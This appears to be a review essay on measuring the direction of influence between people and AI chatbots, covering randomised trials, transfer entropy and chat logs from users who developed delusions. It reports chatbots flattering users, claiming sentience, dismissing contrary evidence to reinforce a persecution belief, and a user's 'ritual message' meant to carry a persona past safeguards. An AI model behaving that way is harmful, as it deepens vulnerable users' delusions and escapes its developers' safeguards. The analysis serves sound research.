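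How much a no-AI group would help depends on the question. A person without a chatbot can't say how close they feel to it, and closeness to a particular chatbot is unlikely to grow over five days without contact. For such outcomes, researchers could randomly assign different numbers of sessions and ask everybody the same question on the same day. A no-AI group is essential for outcomes like comfort with asking friends for advice, which people have with or without a chatbot and which can change after a quarrel or several days of thinking about their relationships. Ideally, that group would think or write about the same topics as the chatbot users.

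The table compares the designs. The last column describes different stages of each trial, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Trial | Length | What the researchers randomly varied | No-AI group | Remaining participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 28 days | Topic; text or voice | No | 39% of those who enrolled |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | Yes, first and last surveys only | 84% of AI groups |
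| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking dose, topic, memory | No, but a separate single-session group | 91% of those who had at least one session |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Memory, questionnaire profile or neither | No | 90% of those who started |

The best evidence for a change in whom people turn to comes from differences between randomised groups. Personal conversations increased willingness to confide in an AI, and a warm AI increased the intention to seek AI companionship. These results are clearer than Ibrahim and colleagues' 0.19, which has no matching baseline, or the trends Akbulut and colleagues found over five days. None of the four trials reports a follow-up of its regular users after a period without the assistant, so a lasting preference remains unproven. Most of the results also rely on what people said they would do, and Shi and colleagues did not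 track whether anyone called their friends less.

### Trials that follow beliefs

People may confide in an assistant without coming to share its opinions. To test whether their opinions move toward the assistant's, researchers need to measure the same belief over several sessions.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians hold four weekly conversations about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. They randomly assigned each person one of four models and kept the topic the same throughout. After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100. These ratings were fairly stable over the four weeks.

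That stability suggests that repeated conversation doesn't automatically weaken people's convictions, but the design could have hidden a change. The first rating came after the first conversation, so the baseline already included any shift during it. In the first three rounds, the website also offered ready-made challenges to the AI, such as telling it it was wrong, which may have made people more resistant. The study had no group without AI, and only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four weeks. The title's claim about susceptible people rests on the finding that people with certain traits, such as greater trust in AI, reported more opinion change. The researchers did not randomise trust, and reported change may differ from actual change.

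*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in a trial of moral judgement. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to favour whatever produces the greatest overall wellbeing. The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed all of them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The researchers used a statistical method to separate each person's inclination toward rules from their inclination toward good consequences.

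Each version strengthened the inclination that it favoured and left the other largely unchanged.

| Inclination | Difference between groups right after the discussion (*d*) | Two weeks later (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Toward rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Toward good consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Because the two versions pushed in different directions, ordinary changes over three weeks can't explain why the groups separated. Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence as deep internalisation, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and two weeks later some may have remembered their earlier answers. Testing them on new dilemmas would show whether they had adopted a principle. The discussion took place in one long session, so the trial shows how an effect lasts but not how the effects of several sessions add up.

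Studies of changes in moral ratings need a comparison group even when the chatbot has a clear aim. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot tried to raise ratings below 5 on a nine-point scale and lower those above 5. Ratings near either end tend to move toward the middle when people answer a second time, so they would tend to move in the chatbot's intended direction even without its influence. The study had only 53 participants, but it included a control chatbot, and the relevant evidence is the difference between the two chatbots' effects.

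Political effects have been less durable. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a GPT-4.1 chatbot played either a political ally who disagreed with the user or an opponent who agreed. The effects had faded by the second survey, and the paper suggests that lasting change may require repeated exposure.

Kirk and colleagues' trial may eventually help answer this. The model argued for a policy in each political conversation, and participants rated their support for it before and after. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the model every week. The researchers have left the results on influence for a separate paper.

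They did report one change in belief. After a month, people who used a relationship-seeking version believed more strongly that AI systems are actually conscious, scoring 4.9 points out of 100 higher than people who used a detached version. After a single session, the difference was 0.9 points and could be due to chance. The relationship-seeking versions talked as if they had feelings and experiences, so a model can apparently change a belief through its manner, without arguing for it.

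### The missing half of the loop

None of these trials measured user-to-model influence. Kirk and colleagues chose steering partly to prevent it, since a participant who persuaded a warm model to be formal would have left their assigned condition. When simulated users asked for such a change halfway through a conversation, models that were given their style in written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. Ibrahim and colleagues limited the user's influence by erasing each conversation. These choices make the model's effect on people easier to identify, but ordinary assistants adapt much more than the models in these trials.

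The memory groups come closer to ordinary use, because what people said one day could shape the replies the next. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the number of personal details in users' messages grew faster when the chatbot had memory, which gave the model more to adapt to, although those users did not report more intimate conversations. The researchers could measure the effect of these added details by asking the model the same question twice, first with a user's stored summary from the first day and then with the one from the last, and comparing the change in its answers with the change in the user's own answers.

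## Estimating direction from the order of messages

Most conversations with assistants take place outside any experiment, and often only a transcript remains. Researchers can still estimate the direction of influence from the order of the messages. They predict each side's next message from that side's own past messages, then test whether adding the other side's past messages improves the prediction. If the model's messages help predict what the user writes next, but the user's messages add little to predictions of what the model writes, the model appears to lead.

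### Predicting one side from the other

The economist Clive Granger formalised this idea in 1969. Suppose that every message has a score, such as how positive its tone is. Let *u<sub>t</sub>* be the user's score at step *t* and *m<sub>t</sub>* the model's. A researcher first predicts the user's score from the user's previous score, then adds the model's previous score:

*u<sub>t</sub> = a + b u<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>*

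*u<sub>t</sub> = a′ + b′ u<sub>t−1</sub> + c m<sub>t−1</sub> + e′<sub>t</sub>*

The last term in each equation is the prediction error. If the errors are reliably smaller in the second equation, the model "Granger-causes" the user's scores. A common measure of the improvement is

*G = ln( Var(e) / Var(e′) )*

If adding the model's messages reduces the variance of the errors from 4 to 3, *G* is ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If adding them doesn't reduce the variance, *G* is 0. Swapping *u* and *m* gives the other direction. The user's own past has to be in both equations because a user who was gloomy a minute ago is probably still gloomy. Without that term, a model that merely copied the gloom would seem to have caused it.

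Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) used equations of this kind in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They had 334 people talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for about five minutes on each of three topics, such as gratitude or depression, and a separate copy of GPT-4 rated the tone of every message from 0 to 10. Each side's previous tone predicted the other's next tone equally well, with a coefficient (*c* in the equation above) of 0.35 in both directions. The coefficients for each side's own previous tone were smaller, at 0.21 for users and 0.18 for the chatbot. The chatbot's previous tone accounted for 46.1% of the explained variation in the user's tone on positive topics and 68.6% on negative ones.

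The larger share on negative topics may partly reflect how those conversations develop. The opening prompt on depression asked people to describe a time when they felt very low, so their first message was bound to be bleak, and later ones could rise toward neutral whatever the chatbot wrote. The tone of both sides did rise on negative topics. One message gives only a rough indication of how far a conversation has moved from its bleak start, and the partner's last message gives a second, so it can improve the prediction even if neither side influences the other. Heffner and colleagues had a comparison group write journal entries, but each person wrote only one entry per topic, so we can't tell from the journals how tone would have changed over several messages without a chatbot.

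### Measuring the improvement in bits

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, applies the same test to probabilities. It doesn't require the relationship to be a straight line. Suppose a user who has been discussing the car-free city centre writes, "I'd vote against it now." Judging only by the user's earlier messages, this statement had a probability of 0.3. Once the model's last message is added, the probability is 0.6. The model's message therefore contributed

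*log<sub>2</sub>(0.6 / 0.3) = 1 bit*

Each bit is a doubling of the probability. If the next statement had a probability of 0.4 before the model's message was added and 0.2 afterwards, the contribution would be −1 bit, because the message made the prediction worse. Transfer entropy is the average over all the user's statements. Writing *U* for the user's past messages and *M* for the model's, it is

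*T<sub>M→U</sub> = E[ log<sub>2</sub> p(u<sub>t</sub> | U, M) − log<sub>2</sub> p(u<sub>t</sub> | U) ] = H(u<sub>t</sub> | U) − H(u<sub>t</sub> | U, M)*

*H* is entropy, the average uncertainty about the user's next statement given what follows the bar. When the relationships are linear and the errors follow a bell curve, transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent, as Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*. For example, the fall in variance from 4 to 3 corresponds to a transfer entropy of half of log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or about 0.21 bits.

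A user who reliably took the opposite view from the model would be just as predictable as one who reliably agreed, so a high value does not mean that the user agreed with the model.

### Scoring whole messages with a language model

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to estimate the probabilities of sentences, because there are far too many possible sentences to do this by counting how often each one occurs. They call the resulting measure semantic transfer entropy.

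To measure the flow from a source to a target, they give the scoring model the conversation up to the end of the target's message. It assigns a probability to each token of that message, based on everything before it. They then run the same text again while blocking the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words, from the target's message to the source's recent messages. The source's words remain in place, but the scoring model can't consult them directly when it predicts the target's. With *n* tokens *x<sub>1</sub>* to *x<sub>n</sub>* in the message, the score is

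*(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ log<sub>2</sub> p(x<sub>i</sub> | full access) − log<sub>2</sub> p(x<sub>i</sub> | source blocked) ]*

Averaging over the target's messages gives a flow in bits per token. The method blocks attention to the source's messages instead of deleting them, because deletion would shift the position of all the later messages and change how the scoring model represents them. Some of the source's content can still leak through, because the model processes the target's earlier replies with full access to the source, and those replies remain visible.

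They applied the method to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, and to 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change. Experienced practitioners had labelled 110 of the sessions high-quality and 23 low-quality. The paper reports the therapist-to-client flow and the difference between the two directions. Subtracting one of these figures from the other gives the client-to-therapist figures in the table.

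| Conversations | From persuader or therapist | Back to persuader or therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Charity persuasion | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| Low-quality therapy | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| High-quality therapy | 0.76 | 0.30 |

A flow of 1.70 bits means that including the persuader's messages in the context made each token of the other person's replies about 3.2 times as probable, on a geometric average. The gain in the other direction was under 4%. Part of this asymmetry may come from the start of the conversation, where the flow from persuaders was highest. When a person has written very little, there is little of their own text to predict from, so nearly all the useful context is in their partner's messages.

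Goodall and colleagues found that the therapist led even in good sessions, though by less than in bad ones, yet they describe good therapy as driven by the client. The difference rests on only 23 bad sessions, and with one of three scoring models it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

Their other two experiments used 3,000 conversations generated by GPT-5-nano and a collection of student essays, so none of the four involved people talking with an assistant. The generated conversations are still useful for testing the measure, because the researchers had instructed some speakers to be rigid and others to be flexible when given new information. The listener's style made no significant difference to the flow (*p* = 0.92), although more should flow into flexible speakers than into rigid ones if the measure captured how far a speaker's mind changes. Only the source's style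 made a significant difference, with an average flow of 0.52 bits from flexible speakers and 0.46 from rigid ones.

### Predictable answers and unchanged minds

A question makes its answer easier to predict without changing any belief. If a fundraiser asks, "Have you heard of this charity?", the reply "No, I haven't" becomes far more probable, so the calculation yields a large flow of influence from the fundraiser to the other person. But the other person already knew they hadn't heard of it. Assistants often end their replies with a question or an offer, so the same error would occur in ordinary chats.

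Persuasion can also occur with little measured flow. Persuaders who told a personal story had a flow about half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't. Goodall and colleagues suggest that a self-contained story does little to help predict the wording of the next reply, though it could still persuade the listener.

The persuasion data record who donated, which allows a direct check. Flow from the persuader did not predict donations (*p* = 0.84), but the margin of error is wide. An increase of one standard deviation in flow could go with odds of donating anywhere from about a quarter lower to a quarter higher. A better check would be to calculate the flow in transcripts from randomised persuasion trials, where researchers measured opinions before and after, and see whether it predicts the change. Until someone does this, 1.70 bits per token measures how far one person's words shape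 another's replies, and its relation to changes in belief is unknown.

### Who leads a story

*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) applies related measures to people and models. Each participant wrote a story with one of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The participant and the model took ten turns each, adding about 25 to 30 words per turn. The analysis covers 87 stories.

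To compare tone, the researchers converted every turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured where it fell on a line from negative words to positive ones. They estimated how strongly the tone of one turn predicted the tone of the next. The slope was 0.232 when the model responded to the user and 0.091 when the user responded to the model, so both adapted, but the model adapted more. The model also followed the user's mood in a slightly more positive tone on average. These regressions leave out the responder's own previous tone, which a Granger test would include. When a sad scene lasts for several turns, the two writers' tones will match partly because they are writing the same scene.

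For the content of the stories, the researchers used surprisal, −log<sub>2</sub> of a token's probability, averaged over a turn. A Llama model supplied the probabilities. Writing *s* for the average surprisal of a turn, they defined three quantities:

*novelty = s(this turn | story so far) − s(this turn | no context)*

*transience = s(partner's next turn | this turn) − s(partner's next turn | no context)*

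*resonance = novelty − transience*

Context usually makes text easier to predict, so novelty and transience are normally negative. Novelty closer to zero means the story so far helped less in predicting the turn. More negative transience means the partner's next turn drew more on this one.

| Average, in bits per token | User's turns | Model's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.42 | −2.08 |
| Transience | −1.03 | −0.68 |
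| Resonance | −0.38 | −1.40 |

Users introduced more new material than the models did, and the models picked up more from the users' turns than users did from the models'. Fundal and Bizzoni conclude that people drove the stories and the models elaborated on them. The transience figures support this, although the paper mistakenly describes the users' transience as higher.

The paper also argues that surprising turns "tend to stick", because resonance rose steeply with novelty (slopes of 0.941 for users and 0.837 for models). But resonance includes novelty by definition, so the slope would be exactly 1 even if novelty had no effect on the partner's next turn. The slopes are below 1 because surprising turns had slightly less effect on what came next, and the reduction was smaller for users.

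The study had no comparison group of people writing with people, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is specific to AI. Leading a story is also different from influencing a person's opinions. A user could invent every plot twist and then take the same model's advice on a divorce.

### Mirrors and shared influence

Methods based on message order can miss influence when each side copies the other, which matters especially for sycophancy. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes two series that copy each other perfectly. In a conversation, the model would repeat the user's last view and the user would then repeat the model's. The user's past messages would already fully predict the user's next one, so the model's message could not improve the prediction. Transfer entropy would be zero in both directions, even though changing a single message would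 change everything after it. If the copying is imperfect, transfer entropy rises above zero but still misstates the strength of the influence.

Therefore, the more closely an assistant echoes its user, the less its messages add to the prediction and the less influence it seems to have. An assistant that keeps a user at 8 by agreeing, as in case A, could score close to zero.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) raise another problem in *Information Flows?*, arguing that transfer entropy can assign to one side information that belongs to both jointly. Suppose a model agrees or objects at random, and the user keeps their view when it agrees and reverses it when it objects. Neither the user's last view nor the model's reply helps predict the user's next view on its own, but together they determine it. Transfer entropy nevertheless assigns the whole bit to the model. The model does influence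 the user in this example, since a different reply would have produced a different view, but James and colleagues object to saying that the bit flowed from the model to the user.

Janzing and colleagues propose defining the strength of an influence by what would happen if someone cut the connection. For a chat, this could mean replacing some of the assistant's replies at random with replies it might have given to someone else, and measuring how much the user's next messages change. This requires an experiment on the user, but researchers can test influence on the model on a computer. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) had sixteen models write replacement turns in conversations between people, and the models converged strongly on the style of the person they were answering.

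### Third causes and shuffled partners

An outside event, such as the shop closing in case C, can influence both the user and the model. If the user mentions the closure, the model may reply with arguments about lost trade, and that reply will predict the user's change of mind even though the closure caused it. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which fits a model with hidden states to chats from people who developed delusions, acknowledges that Granger causality is vulnerable to such outside causes.

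A researcher who has a record of the third cause can add its past to both sides of the comparison, as James and colleagues explain. But this can also hide real influence. If the assistant recommended the newspaper in which the user read about the shop, adding the user's newspaper reading would make the assistant's contribution disappear, because its effect passed through the newspaper.

Comparing each message with one from a shuffled partner helps control for causes that affect everybody. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) did this in *Who Accommodates Whom?* with 1,319 GPT-4o conversations from WildChat. They measured how similar each message was to the partner's previous one in its use of ten kinds of small words, such as pronouns and articles, then subtracted its similarity to a random message from another conversation. The remaining similarity was 0.068 for the model and 0.037 for users, on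 a scale where 1 means an identical mix of these words. The model did most of its adapting in its first reply and then stayed level, while users kept drifting slowly toward the model. This drift appeared with all ten random sets of shuffled partners.

It came only from pronouns, including "I". People also said "I" less and less over the course of each of 500 phone calls between strangers, so the decline may be part of settling into a conversation. GPT-4o rarely says "I", so a user who says it less will resemble GPT-4o more without having been influenced by it. Shuffling should remove most of this effect, since that user's messages would also come to resemble GPT-4o's messages to other people.

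Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of the topic, however, unless the shuffled partner was discussing the same thing. In Chen and colleagues' data, the users' remaining similarity was 0.055 in coding conversations and 0.018 in conversations that fit none of the listed topics. The problem is greater for nouns. Blevins measures convergence as

*P(reply has the feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)*

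For common English nouns, this was 0.442 for the model and 0.141 for users. Two people discussing a recipe will both write "oven", regardless of who is leading the conversation.

Blevins found no consistent change in convergence over the course of conversations. This is compatible with the drift that Chen and colleagues report, because a user who adapts by the same small amount at every turn could still end up much closer to the model. The result also depends on which feature is measured. In 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* found convergence in meaning about 77% of the time but divergence in style about 57% of the time.

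### What the scoring model finds easy

Language models may predict AI-written text better than human text, which could distort a comparison between a user and an assistant. If the scoring model already gives the assistant's next word a probability of 0.8, the user's messages can improve the prediction by at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. If it gives the user's next word a probability of 0.1, the assistant's messages can improve the prediction by up to 3.3 bits. The assistant would then appear to lead because its own words were already easy to predict. Cleaning the text can also affect the comparison. Fundal and Bizzoni had an OpenAI model correct the users' spelling, and they acknowledge that this may have made the human text more like a model's.

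Repeating the analysis with several scoring models is a useful check. Goodall and colleagues used three. The persuader led with all of them, but the estimated flow ranged from 1.70 to 2.61 bits per token, so the direction is more trustworthy than the amount. Three models trained on similar text could still share a bias in favour of AI writing. Researchers could test for this by measuring conversations in which a person and an assistant swap roles, so that each leads once. If the assistant scores as the leader in both roles, the scoring model is biased.

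### Gaps between sessions

Transfer entropy is easiest to apply when measurements come at regular intervals. Jiang and colleagues recorded a remotely controlled robot and the person facing it ten times a second, and tested whether the robot's movements over the previous two seconds predicted the distance between them. People tended to step back after the robot had finished approaching and to step forward as soon as it began to retreat. The researchers had to allow for the robot's latest movement, because the distance changes when either of them moves. The data covered six people and about 15 minutes.

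A user's messages may come a minute apart on Monday evening and then stop until Friday. Treating Friday's first message as the next step after Monday's last one ignores everything the user did in between. The analyst also has to choose how far back to look. For the persuasion data, Goodall and colleagues chose 16 turns by comparing real conversations with versions whose messages they had shuffled. For the therapy sessions, they looked back five turns. Windows this short would miss an idea that a user picked up in one session and adopted a week later. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of a particular message from that of cumulative exposure, and a short window can capture only something close to the effect of a particular message.

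For use over months, the session may be a better unit than the message. The user writes the first message of each session before the assistant has said anything new, so that message shows what has lasted since the previous session. A researcher could test whether the assistant's position in one session predicts the user's opening position in the next, controlling for the user's previous opening position, and then repeat the test with longer lags. A user with twelve sessions provides only eleven pairs of consecutive sessions, so the analysis would need many users. It should compare each user with their own average, because cheerful people tend to have cheerful conversations, and pooling all users would make this tendency look like influence. Many opening messages will also be about unrelated topics, such as recipes, and may not show the user's position.

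## Chat logs from users who developed delusions

Some people have developed delusions during long and intensive use of a chatbot. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", although it isn't a recognised diagnosis. Most reported cases involve delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) mentions the alternative name "AI-associated delusions". Researchers disagree about whether chatbots amplify these beliefs or only echo them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues studied this question using 390,447 messages that 19 people had exchanged with chatbots. They tested whether each side's messages help predict the other's, an approach similar to Granger causality.

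### The people and their conversations

Many of the 19 users came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and journalists referred some of the others. Ten mostly used GPT-4o, one mostly used GPT-5, and the researchers could not tell which model the other eight used. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened in the same logs, which contain 4,761 conversations. Half had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067.

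Members of the support group already believed that a chatbot had harmed them, so the sample probably overrepresents cases in which the chatbot led the user. People whose chatbot endorsed strange ideas without convincing them had little reason to volunteer, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusions.

On average across participants, the chatbots praised or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages, ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. One came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

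In the individual chat logs, influence ran in both directions. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. In another log, the user shared articles and friends' accounts that contradicted the idea of a sentient AI. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

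Moore and colleagues also looked at which messages tended to follow which. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. But the baseline came from all the logs, including conversations about physics or careers. In a romantic role-play, both sides will write romantic messages whoever started it, so the ratio would be high even if the chatbot had led. Conversations also continued for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have both flirted more and stayed longer.

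### Deciding which messages are delusional

To separate the two directions, Mehta and colleagues first needed to label every message. A message counted as endorsing a delusion if it presented something physically impossible, logically impossible or highly implausible as true, rather than as a joke, metaphor or fiction. This distinction is hard to make in these logs because one participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

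Google's Gemini 3 Flash model read each message along with the three before it and scored the match from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as an endorsement. By this rule, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages endorsed a delusion. The difference alone does not show which side led, since a user can state an idea once and the chatbot can then repeat it in every reply.

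The classifier's label matched the majority view of three human raters for 75% of the chatbot messages and 67% of the user messages it flagged as delusional. It found 82% of the chatbot messages and 80% of the user messages that the raters considered delusional. The raters agreed with each other only moderately.

These accuracy figures are based on only 20 chatbot messages and 20 user messages. The classifier had flagged half of the messages in each set, so the figures may overstate the share of delusional messages it found in the full logs. If one in ten of the 153,244 unflagged user messages endorsed a delusion, the classifier would have found only about 55% of all user messages that did.

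Showing the classifier earlier messages can also bias the estimates of influence. Suppose the chatbot writes that it has awakened and the user answers, "I felt it too." The reply makes sense only in context, and the classifier's instructions allowed it to use context to resolve ambiguity. But if a delusional message makes the classifier more likely to label an innocent reply delusional, neighbouring messages will tend to receive the same label, and the model will count an effect of the labelling as influence.

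### Four pathways

In the statistical model, delusional messages from either the user or the chatbot can influence later messages from either one, which gives four pathways. Each pathway has a strength, *β*, and a decay rate, *λ*.

The model predicts log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a message endorses a delusion divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. With *H* for the human and *C* for the chatbot, and the source of the influence written first, the equations are

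*log-odds(user's message) = α<sub>H</sub> + β<sub>CH</sub> z<sub>CH</sub> + β<sub>HH</sub> z<sub>HH</sub>*

*log-odds(chatbot's message) = α<sub>C</sub> + β<sub>HC</sub> z<sub>HC</sub> + β<sub>CC</sub> z<sub>CC</sub>*

Each *α* is a baseline, and each *z* is the influence that has built up along one pathway. It changes once per turn of the party receiving the influence:

*z<sub>new</sub> = e<sup>−λ</sup> (z<sub>old</sub> + u)*

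Here *u* is the number of delusional messages the source has sent since the receiver's last turn. When measuring a sender's influence on itself, *u* is 1 if that sender's previous message was delusional and 0 otherwise. The decay factor applies to new messages as well as old ones, so a message has already lost some strength by the first turn it can affect.

A user's influence on the chatbot has an estimated strength of 5.68 and a decay rate of 1.51. One delusional message from the user therefore adds 5.68 × e<sup>−1.51</sup>, or 1.25, to the log-odds of the chatbot's next reply. Multiplying by e<sup>−1.51</sup> again gives 0.28 for the reply after that. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table. The last column gives the total effect of one message over all later turns, assuming the conversation continues.

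| Pathway | Strength | Decay rate | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.0 |

When an average participant sends the first delusional message in a conversation, the chance that the chatbot's next reply will endorse a delusion rises from about 7% to 21%. When the chatbot sends the first one, the chance that the participant's next message will be delusional rises from about 5% to 8%.

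### How long the influence lasts

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but short-lived influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. The user's influence falls by half in 0.46 turns and the chatbot's in 0.81 turns. The chatbot's influence becomes the larger of the two between the second and third turns, but by then both are close to zero. Summed over the turns that follow it, a delusional message from the user affects the chatbot more than one from the chatbot affects the user (1.6 against 0.9).

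The size of the user's immediate effect is also less certain than it appears from the current estimate. An earlier version of the paper put the strength of that pathway at 2.57, with a margin of error from −3.16 to 8.31, much wider than the current margin of 4.35 to 7.01. With the earlier version's strength and decay rate, the user's effect on the chatbot's next reply would be about 0.6, hardly more than the chatbot's effect on the user.

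Two people supplied about 48% of all the messages. The model allows the strength of influence to vary between participants but gives everyone the same decay rates, so the estimates of how long influence lasts may largely reflect those two people.

The decay rates are also a poor guide to what happens over weeks or months. The model measures time in turns, so a reply after a night's sleep counts the same as a reply after ten seconds. It also resets every *z* to zero at the start of each conversation, so a user who went to bed convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics would start the next morning's conversation at their usual baseline. The reset would also erase the history behind the ritual message that one user carried between conversations to preserve what earlier ones had produced.

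### The chatbot's influence on itself

The table shows the effects of single messages, but delusional messages often arrived close together, and their effects added up. The chatbot's accumulated influence on itself averaged 1.09 across its messages, which multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about three. Its accumulated influence on users averaged 0.38, which multiplies the odds of a delusional user message by about 1.5.

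These averages depend on both how often each side endorsed delusions and how much effect each message had. A chatbot's delusional message had less effect on the user than a user's had on the chatbot, but the chatbots sent more than twice as many (59,822, compared with 27,677).

A plausible explanation for the chatbot's influence on itself is that it stays consistent with its earlier replies in the conversation. If those replies treat a theory as a great discovery, later ones may do the same. In the earlier version of their paper, Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push. They recommend testing whether a model can recover after it has sent a harmful message. Tests with simulated delusional users mostly examine how a model responds to the user's messages.

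But a run of delusional replies can also come from the task. If a user asks for twenty chapters of a cosmic theory, the chatbot may produce twenty delusional messages because each one carries out the same request. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with non-delusional ones, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and regenerating the next reply.

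A chatbot's influence on itself is also not direct evidence about the user. It could keep a delusion going for a hundred turns while the user paid less and less attention. Its messages can change the user's beliefs only through the chatbot-to-user pathway, which is the pathway in dispute.

### Amplifying a delusion or echoing it

Delusions have often drawn on the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of people with schizophrenia whose delusions featured an "influencing machine" connected to the patient's bed by invisible wires. Radio and television later shaped what delusions were about without necessarily causing them. Chatbots may have done the same, in which case the 19 users would have followed much the same path whatever the chatbots wrote.

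To test this, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and fitted the model again. They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the actual sequence of labels. It was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the reduced one. Doubling the difference gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988. The removed pathway had three parameters (its average strength, the variation in strength between people, and its decay rate), so the test has three degrees of freedom. If the pathway contributed nothing, the statistic would average about 3 and would exceed 16 in only about one in a thousand samples.

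Chance can't explain an improvement of that size, but with so many messages, even a slight gain in prediction produces a very large statistic. Averaged over the 180,921 user messages, the gain is about 0.012 bits per message. For comparison, if one knew only that 15.3% of user messages endorse delusions, the uncertainty about each label would be about 0.62 bits. Including the chatbot's messages made the correct label for a user's message about 0.8% more probable on average. That average includes long stretches in which neither side wrote anything delusional, so the effect at critical moments could be much larger.

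The result rules out one version of the echo theory, in which the chatbot's messages add nothing to what the model can predict from the user's own. A common cause, such as the conversation's topic, could still explain the result. Suppose a user has equal numbers of conversations about recipes and about a cosmic theory, all the same length. Neither side endorses a delusion in the recipe conversations. In the conversations about the cosmic theory, the user and the chatbot each endorse one in half of their messages, at random and without influencing each other.

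If the user's last message was ordinary, there is a one-in-three chance that the conversation is about the cosmic theory, so the chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion is one in six. If the chatbot's last message endorsed a delusion, the conversation must be about the theory, and the chance rises to one in two. Knowing the chatbot's message triples the predicted chance, even though the message had no effect on the user.

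The model can make this error because it gives each person a single baseline for all their conversations. The user's recent messages partly reveal what kind of conversation it is, but the classifier mislabels some of them. The less accurately the user's past messages are labeled, the more the chatbot's messages will seem to add. A manic episode, lack of sleep or drug use could have a similar effect by changing what the user wrote for several days, which would also change the chatbot's replies. The logs contain no official diagnoses or measures of mental health, so the researchers cannot adjust for such causes.

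The logs also leave out some of what the users did. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for a different reply, and the researchers kept only one branch of each conversation. If a user rejected three sober replies and continued from a fourth that called them a prophet, the analysed log would show only the fourth, and the user's selection would look like influence by the chatbot.

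The errors can also understate the chatbot's role. Mehta and colleagues describe this kind of predictive dependence as necessary but not sufficient for influence, but close copying can hide influence from tests for it. A chatbot that repeated a user's delusion could therefore have helped sustain it, while this model would attribute most of that effect to the user.

### Making an existing belief worse

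A chatbot could also do harm without starting a delusion. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average patient in hospital with psychotic symptoms. The patients differed in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed they were. A chatbot that is always available to discuss a strange theory might make someone who had lived comfortably with the theory more preoccupied with it and more convinced of it. Similarly, a Stanford University article (2026) quotes Moore as saying that a chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm "can be destabilizing to a user who is primed for delusion."

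The four-pathway model cannot test this idea directly. Its labels record whether a message endorses a delusion, so a message from someone mildly curious about a theory could receive the same label as one from someone who has left their job over it. A rise in conviction would show up only if it made delusional messages more frequent.

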